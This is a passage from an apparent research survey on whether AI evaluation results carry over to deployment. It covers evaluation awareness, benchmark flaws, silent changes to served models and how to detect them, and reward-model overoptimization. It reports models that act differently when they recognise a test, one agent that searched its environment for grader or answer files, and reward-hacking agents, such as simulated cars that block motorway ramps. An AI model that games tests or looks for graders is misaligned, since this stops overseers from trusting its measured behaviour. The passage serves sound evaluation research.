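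A single average over tests and real use can't show whether a model behaves differently in the two. If the average covers equal numbers of each, a model that behaves well in every test and never in use scores the same as one that behaves well half the time in both.

If a model behaves differently in tests and in real use, how much that matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. A model that wrote a working exploit in a test can write one, however it behaves in use. But the developer needs to correct a claim about how often the model does so in use, and may have to withdraw a claim that the rate stays below some limit.

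Vishwarupe and colleagues would estimate the differential by rerunning the test tasks on the same model version in a realistic context and scoring them by the same rule. They would then remove suspicious features one at a time to see which matter. If nobody can construct a believable everyday version of a task, they would report the differential as unknown. They applied the method only to published incidents and did not measure a differential. The OpenAI and Apollo case lacked a rerun in conditions like ordinary use.

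A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use without recognizing that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 24 percentage points on its sycophancy scale depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

### Comparing awareness in tests and in ordinary use

An easier check, which Williams and colleagues also used, is to compare how often a model mentions testing during tests and during ordinary use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to Beam, an open-weight model. A second language model read Beam's reasoning and replies and marked any statement that Beam was being tested. To stand in for real traffic, Reflection used prompts based on WildChat, the public collection of older chats. It then compared the rate of such statements on these prompts with the rates in its own safety tests.

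The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and Reflection thinks this may help it resist.

However, WildChat isn't Beam's own traffic, and simple chats are a poor baseline for tests that involve tool use. Reflection also accepts that a model may recognise a test without saying so. The comparison covered only safety tests. In a separate test of DNA design, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing that helped. Similar rates of stated awareness therefore give less reason to worry about those safety tests, but they can't show that ED is zero.

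### Coding benchmarks and real software work

Coding benchmark results seem like good candidates to carry over to real use, because the problems come from real projects and a program can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a specific function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

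About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Many of those may therefore have been problems where a correct fix could fail.

OpenAI also found errors that inflated scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes, so a higher score could mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training. Epoch AI's independent assessment, *SWE-bench Verified*, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

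OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automated screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 (34.1%) to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, though the screening may have missed some.

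The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving all the sound ones would earn only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from tasks whose tests cover too little of the requested feature, which lets an incomplete fix pass. The engineers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

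Even with repaired tests, a fix could pass without being useful. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, would have rejected many of these fixes, for reasons including poor code quality.

Maintainers would reject some fixes that pass the tests, which affects comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of its passing fixes. Model B passes on 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept seven in ten of its passing fixes. Model A has the better score, but it produces acceptable fixes for 40% of tasks, compared with 49% for model B. Detecting this would require maintainers to review a sample of fixes from both models.

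### A coverage record

A developer can show the limits of a test by listing the environments it covered next to those in which people use the model. Suppose the company with the support assistant runs 1,000 independent test tickets and sees no serious failure, such as the assistant making a promise the company can't keep. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of ticket | Clean trials | Share of use | 95% upper bound on failures |
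|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Hard | 190 | 45% | 1.6% |
| About a non-refundable product | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| Assistant issues the refund itself | 0 | 5% | No inference |

For the test as a whole, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But the same results are compatible with an assistant that handles simple and hard tickets perfectly, fails on 26% of tickets about non-refundable products, and fails every time it issues a refund itself. Its failure rate in use would be 0.10 × 26% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.6%, about 25 times the bound. The record also shows that the easiest way to improve the test is to cover the two neglected kinds of ticket before adding more simple ones.

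To justify a figure in the last row, the company would need an argument that links that environment to one it tested. For example, if a filter blocks every refund that a human hasn't approved, the company can test the filter. The robot results show that similarity between two environments is weak support on its own.

Each row should also record the system prompt, tools, model version and date, so that someone can repeat the test, along with any cases the testers excluded and any signs that the model recognised the test. Kaur would add the exact number of failures and trials, what counts as a trial, and how strongly the trials depend on one another. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had drawn five replies per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies,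 so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is what users would experience. In nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Experiments could help resolve the dispute for failures that are fairly common. Developers could publish forecasts and check them after release, as in deployment simulation, but also include environments the test left out and have people check a sample of the grades. If the forecasts held across several models and new environments, representative tests would deserve the trust their supporters place in them. If errors varied from model to model, as they did in the robot tasks, each new combination of model and environment would need its own measurements in real use.

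Checking for the effects of evaluation awareness requires running the same task both as a test and in real work. Reflection has started something close to this with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Beam runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office, setting prices and ordering stock for real customers, and Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into environments that it can replay many times. If Beam acted the same way in the replays as it had originally, that would be good evidence that results from this kind of test carry over to real use. The project is still under way, and a vending business would provide few chances to observe the most dangerous behaviour.

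Outcomes in use can't show whether test results carry over for rare catastrophic failures. So a developer would need a test that reliably detects the danger in models known to have it and rarely flags models known to be safe. Even then, the result for a new model would carry over only if the danger were no better hidden in it than in the models known to be dangerous.

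## Is the model in use the model that was tested?

A test result applies to one model instance, but customers request a model by name and usually can't tell which instance answers them. Routing software picks one of many servers for each request, and the provider can change the weights, instructions, filters or hardware without changing the name. For example, the provider can save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (*quantization*), which alters the outputs slightly. So even a test that covers every kind of support ticket may not apply to the instance that answers those tickets.

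### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The instance can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025, without any new model:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%, as InfoQ (2025) reports.
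- From August 25, a configuration error on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the word fragments a model writes) that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips, disturbed the selection of likely tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

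An average success rate would have hidden much of the first fault. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model solves 80% of problems on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success falls by 0.16 points, far too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points. But the routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so success would have fallen by the full 20 points for a customer whose requests kept going there.

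InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowered quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not check this directly because the model names stayed the same throughout.

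### When a name identifies a system

Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two assertions: that a configuration had a certain property when testers evaluated it, and that people who later use the same name reach that configuration.

Let r(i; c) be the configuration that the name i leads to on occasion c. The name is stable over a context C, such as two months or all customers in one country, if r(i; c) is the same on every occasion in C. A claim is *bound* if its name is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that testers evaluated, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

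Some model names openly move to newer versions of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Branch names in Git, the software in which programmers record versions of their code, also move to newer work by design. But Git gives each saved version an identifier computed from its contents, so that identifier can't later refer to something else.

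Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine AI developers publish about the models they serve. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names. Only Anthropic had published a safety evaluation that names the exact version customers can call, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect them to the versions customers call, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one. One person did the scoring from public documents, so the study doesn't show what the companies track internally.

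OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, which comes with some responses, looks like a more precise reference because it is supposed to identify the configuration that served the request. To test whether it stays the same, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026, using the same account, seed and settings every time. They collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 per name.

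| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Researchers widely treat the dated names as fixed versions, but each came with at least 37 fingerprints, so the field can't serve as a stable reference. The study recorded the fingerprints but not the models' behaviour, so it can't show whether the underlying systems behaved differently. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. OpenAI doesn't fully disclose what a fingerprint depends on, so a new one could reflect a changed filter or just a different machine.

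Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployed version with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A tester can record the hash and use it to call the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

### Comparing output samples

Without a reliable label, customers can look for changes in behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two probability distributions. P is the distribution of completions from a reference, which can be a copy of published weights or the same service at an earlier date. Q is the distribution from the service now. The hypothesis is that P = Q, and the test has four steps:

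1. The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten completions per prompt from each side.
2. For every pair of completions of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The distance between the two sides is the average agreement within the reference, plus the average agreement within the service, minus twice the average agreement between them. If agreement is 0.30 within each side and 0.26 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08.
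4. The tester shuffles the completions between the two sides many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester rejects the hypothesis.

The test needs only ordinary outputs from the provider. With false alarms held to 5%, it detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. It did much worse when the only difference was that the weights had 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision.

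Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each test cost less than $1. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Chance would explain only one or two of these at a 5% false-alarm rate. Some services' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have.

If testers can run the reference model themselves, they need fewer outputs from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one completion per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference. The test then ranks the service's tokens by their probability under the reference. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

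### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to detect changes to a model from a single token of output. They test whether the log probabilities for one fixed prompt have the same distribution on two occasions.

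The log probabilities vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, because a request's result depends on which machine handles it and which other requests the machine processes at the same time. The tester therefore sends the letter "x" ten times on each occasion and averages the log probability of each token. If a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i, and n tokens appeared, the difference is

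S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.14, then S = (0.12 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.09. Shuffling the 20 responses between the two occasions shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The test is sensitive because almost any change to a model's weights slightly shifts its log probabilities, whatever the prompt. It detected the change after one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. However, when Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working services on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers, only 23% returned the log probabilities that the test needs.

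### Border inputs

A newer method gets most of this sensitivity from ordinary text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, a model always chooses its top token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. A border input sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

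The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks the model by taking three new samples per prompt. If the model has not changed, each prompt should still produce the same set of first tokens.

One prompt isn't enough for this. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all show the same token in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of checks, even if nothing has changed. With five independent prompts, this would happen on all of them in only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of checks. Chauvin and colleagues average the difference in token frequencies over the prompts and raise an alarm if the average is large enough.

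### Cost and error rates

The table compares the three methods. Accuracy here is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Access needed | Smallest change detected | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output samples | Text and a reference | 42 fine-tuning steps, more than half the time | $146 | 0.67 |
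| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | One fine-tuning step | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | One fine-tuning step | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first two accuracy figures come from the second method's developers, who made many deliberately small changes to five models. Gao and colleagues designed their test for larger changes, so the 0.67 understates how well it detects when a provider has swapped the model. The figure for border inputs comes from tests on nine models.

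Frequent checks also produce more false alarms than a single audit. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold reduces them but delays the detection of real changes, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring. Accumulating evidence over successive checks, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does, can ease this trade-off.

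In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services hourly for more than four months. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers replied to questions about earlier cases but would not share details, though one said it makes changes regularly. In 2026, the border-input method detected eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different, larger model. Nobody knows how many of the other alarms were false or how many changes the methods missed.

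The 2025 study found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A few months later, that model's responses carried 129 different fingerprints. The two results can both be right, because the periods don't overlap and the alarm threshold was high. They suggest that a service's responses can carry many fingerprints while its behaviour stays fairly steady.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, a request had a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server. At that rate, a daily check of 15 independent requests has only an 11% chance of reaching one (1 − 0.992¹⁵). If 16% of requests reach a faulty server, the chance rises to 93%, but a few odd replies among 15 might not trigger an alarm. With sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same server, a tester might also never reach a faulty server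 while other customers reach one every time.

### Attestation by the provider

The provider could instead prove which system it runs. In *cryptographic attestation*, the model runs inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware records the weights and the serving configuration when the model starts, then signs each answer with a key tied to that record. Changing any recorded component changes the record, so an auditor can check that a signed answer came from the evaluated configuration without seeing the weights.

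According to Ristea and Mavroudis, this protects against a threat that outside tests can't rule out. A provider that knows the test prompts can adjust a new version to answer them as the old one did. Testers can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but that still doesn't prove that the model is the same. Outside testers may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

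Attestation depends on the provider's cooperation, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system and is willing to cheat. It would also require hardware and key management that AI services don't yet have at scale. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer are even less practical. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) cite an example in which one proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

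Attestation and sensitive outside tests can both show that something changed, but they may raise the same alarm for a move to new hardware as for the loss of a safety filter.

### Deciding whether a change matters

To find out what a change did, a team can run the old and new versions on the same fixed requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure for this. Let g_t(x) be the kind of outcome version t chooses for request x, such as answering or handing over to a human. The share of requests whose outcome differs between versions is

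D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Suppose the company with the support assistant runs 200 fixed tickets on both versions:

| | New version answers | New version hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 150 | 6 |
| Old version hands over | 6 | 38 |

Both versions answer 156 tickets and hand over 44, so a report of totals would show no difference. But 12 tickets had a different outcome (D = 12 / 200 = 6%), and these are the ones to inspect. If the six that the assistant no longer hands over are disputes that a human should decide, the update has made the assistant worse.

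Abbas and colleagues point out that a D above zero isn't necessarily a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. The difference may also be due to chance. If two runs of the old version produce different outcomes on 5% of the tickets, a D of 6% is little evidence of a change. D can also be zero when something important has gone wrong. If the new version answers the same tickets but quotes the wrong refund period, every outcome stays the same, so the team also has to grade the answers.

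*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for companies that build on someone else's model. The company writes down what its product requires of the model, groups its test requests by what could go wrong, and blocks or reviews an update if the model's score on any group falls below that group's threshold. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. For a coding assistant, the company might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the right format, and that the code contain no security violations.

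One study tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each run by hand three to five times through Claude's website. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra information that a program would not expect. A company that looked only at overall correctness could have missed these failures.

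The trial also produced one possible case of a silent change. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while output from Sonnet 4.5 stayed stable. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests a change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Chance seems at least as likely, because the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A model that gets a task right 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), so a few runs aren't enough to tell a change from chance.

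Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory. They chose the prompts and thresholds by judgement, have no measure of how much relevant behaviour the prompts cover, and could not see which version the website served. The trial shows that the procedure can find broken formats, but not how often it would catch a harmful update or block a harmless one.

### Which changes should void a test result

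On a strict view, a result applies only to the configuration tested, so any change voids it. Ristea and Mavroudis come close to this when they write that a deployed system needs a new certificate if it differs from the certified one. The best argument for the strict view is that people are bad at predicting which changes matter. A compiler bug made Claude's answers worse, and the changes behind the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial individually. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, their test could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

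The objections to the strict view are mostly practical. If every new fingerprint counted as a change, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would have needed 163 evaluations in two months. Developers would either ignore the rule or evaluate so hastily that the results meant little. The rule would also discourage them from quickly fixing a filter that someone had learned to evade.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded response. A provider would disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, and would update its documentation if the model's behaviour on a large set of reference prompts drifted past a threshold. It would repeat the full evaluation only if the change shifted capabilities or refusals by more than a set amount or introduced a new dangerous ability. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they accept that a provider could tune its model to the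 reference prompts while its behaviour drifts on others.

A graded response seems right for common failures, because a team can check for those with little effort after each change. If none of 200 randomly chosen tickets has a different outcome after a change, the true share of differences is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. But a change could make a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests ten times as common, and the 200 tickets would still probably all look normal. For severe and rare failures, the strict view is more convincing, at least for changes to weights, filters and tools. The developer would otherwise have to show by some other argument that the change can't affect the danger.

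Providers could settle much of the dispute with records they probably already have. They could take a random sample of past changes and run both the full safety evaluation and the cheap tests on the versions before and after each one. Repeated runs of the same version would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The comparisons would show how often each kind of change altered a relevant failure rate and how often the cheap tests missed it. If none of 100 hardware changes altered a failure rate by more than an agreed amount, the 95% upper bound on the share of hardware changes that do would be about 3%, and a provider could reasonably keep its earlier results after the next hardware change. If prompt edits often altered a rate and the cheap tests missed it, each edit would need a full evaluation.

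Outside researchers could start with open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues already have 290 altered versions of five such models from their 2025 study, with changes ranging from barely detectable to severe. They measured how well each method detected the changes. Running safety tests on the same versions would show how large a change has to be before a model, for example, complies with more harmful requests.

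## Does the match survive further optimization?

Even if a company deploys exactly the instance it tested, the score can stop matching what was wanted once the company starts to improve that instance. Developers use the score repeatedly, selecting the best-scoring version and starting the next round from it. Each round takes the system further from the cases in which somebody checked that the score tracks the true value.

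### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This leaves open how much pressure is too much, and whether the measure merely stops helping or starts to do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, address both questions in a very simple model, where the score is the true value plus an independent error:

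M = V + error.

Suppose a support assistant drafts many replies to a ticket and sends the one with the highest score. The quality V of the drafts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.25. A draft with score M then has an expected quality of

M × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 M.

A draft that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, so on average 0.6 of its score is error. Selecting for a high score also selects for error, because a draft can score high by being good or by being overrated, and the top draft is usually both. If the errors are normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, so the company should send the top draft.

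### Thin and heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A normal distribution has thin tails, so a search almost never finds an extreme value. Extreme values are still rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but a long search will probably find one.

Two hypothetical graders score drafts. Grader A's errors are normally distributed with variance 0.1. Grader B scores 999 drafts in 1,000 exactly right and gives the remaining one 10 extra points, whatever its quality. Both graders' scores have a correlation of about 0.95 with true quality.

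| Drafts per ticket | Quality of the draft chosen by A | Quality of the draft chosen by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.37 |

With ten drafts, B is the slightly better grader. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft gets the extra points and wins because of them. The average winning score under B rises from 1.6 with 10 drafts to 7.7 with 1,000, so a team that watched only the score would think the longer search had been very successful.

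Grader B is a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, since its errors never exceed 10 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze what happens as selection becomes ever stricter. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and V among the top-scoring options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, further selection eventually stops improving quality. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, the correlation among the top options becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

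Their rough rules for how selective one can safely be depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. If the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.99 and the errors are heavy-tailed, they warn against choosing from anything narrower than the top 14%. With normal errors and the same correlation, their approximation allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion. A team that has measured only the correlation doesn't know which rule applies, because the correlation depends almost entirely on ordinary outputs and the danger is in outputs the team has hardly seen.

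*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of quality. If both are normally distributed and quality varies more than the error, the outcome is benign however the two are related. Quality keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and quality vanishes among the top options. The paper also constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options, so expected quality falls towards its minimum as selection increases. This could happen to a support assistant if the grader most overrated replies that falsely tell customers their problem is fixed. In the constructed case, a thinner error tail makes quality fall faster, so tail thickness isn't a sufficient guide either. This is one constructed example, and it is unknown how often real graders behave like it.

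### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Their GPT-3 models are long out of date, but much of the later work starts from their experiment. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a substitute:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters plays the part of the human raters. Its rating, the *gold* score, counts as the true value V.
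2. It labels 100,000 pairs of answers according to which one it rates higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. Their rating is the score M.
4. The researchers optimize a language model against M and track what happens to V.

The researchers used two optimizers, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest M.

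They measured how far each optimizer had moved the model by the model's *KL divergence* from its starting point. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the optimized model writes. If every answer it still writes has become ten times as likely, the KL divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

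- Best-of-n sampling: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes them. Both depend on the optimizer and the reward model. The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. The following example calculates that point with invented coefficients.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of V is α − 2βd, so V peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and V = 1. Best-of-n sampling reaches this peak with about 147 samples.

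For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so V peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 and V ≈ 1.8.

At a KL divergence of 9, best-of-n sampling would already have fallen from 1 to 0.75, while reinforcement learning would have reached 1.68 and still be climbing. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the model and to overoptimize it, and it peaked at a higher gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one optimizer may therefore be too loose or too strict for another, even though both use the same score. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against M instead of KL divergence.

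The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

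Gao and colleagues think that selection for noise explains part of the lost gain, but that the decline occurs because the model, as it changes, writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops improving the answers.

The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. Its language models were also too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

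### What later experiments added

Some newer training methods learn directly from pairs of answers and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted them well when the gold score was replaced with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

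The 2022 experiment gave no clear rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log N, K),

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the optimizer may use. This confirms the early square-root rise and implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of N. A thousand comparisons would support a K of about 7, up to a constant, and a million would support about 14. The gain would then increase by a factor of √2, or 41%, for a thousand times as much data. More feedback does postpone the failure, but at this rate a developer can't expect to buy its way out of it.

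### Proxies that correlate only at the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why people choose scores that later fail. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the *base policy*, and picks a score that correlates with the true value under that behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimizing a system for such a score and getting less true value than the base policy gave.

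One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The aim is short journeys, and the score is average speed. In normal traffic, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But the optimized cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway, which let the traffic already on it move quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so ordinary traffic data would not have shown that the score rewards it.

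Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. Let ΔM and ΔV be the gains over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation under the base policy. Then

ΔV ≥ (ΔM − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The χ² divergence is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. If everything the new system does is three times as common as it was under the base policy, χ² is 3 − 1 = 2. With r = 0.9 and a score gain of 1, the true gain is then at least (1 − √0.38) / 0.9 ≈ 0.43. If the same score gain required behaviour ten times as common as before, χ² would be 9 and the lower bound would fall to −0.34, so improvement would no longer be guaranteed. The KL divergence would rise only from 1.1 to 2.3, so it penalises such unusual behaviour much less.

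This suggests subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with the χ² divergence. The penalty should cover the situations a system gets into as well as its choices in each one, because small differences in choices can add up over a long task. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four of the paper's environments. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and choices |
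|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any penalty was far better than none. For the language model, which gave single answers, the two kinds of penalty did almost equally well. The kind mattered much more in the blood glucose task, where the system makes many decisions in a row, which is probably closer to what an agent does on a long task. However, these figures use the best-performing strength of each penalty, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

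### Judging the updates that are actually proposed

A score can rank systems well overall and still be a poor measure of the changes an optimizer proposes. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property *improvement fidelity*. Fidelity is high if the change in score from an update (ΔM) and the change in true value after deployment (ΔV) agree in sign and order across the updates that the improvement process actually proposes. Trial-level surrogacy concerns similar agreement across past releases, but an optimizer may propose kinds of updates that are rare in that record.

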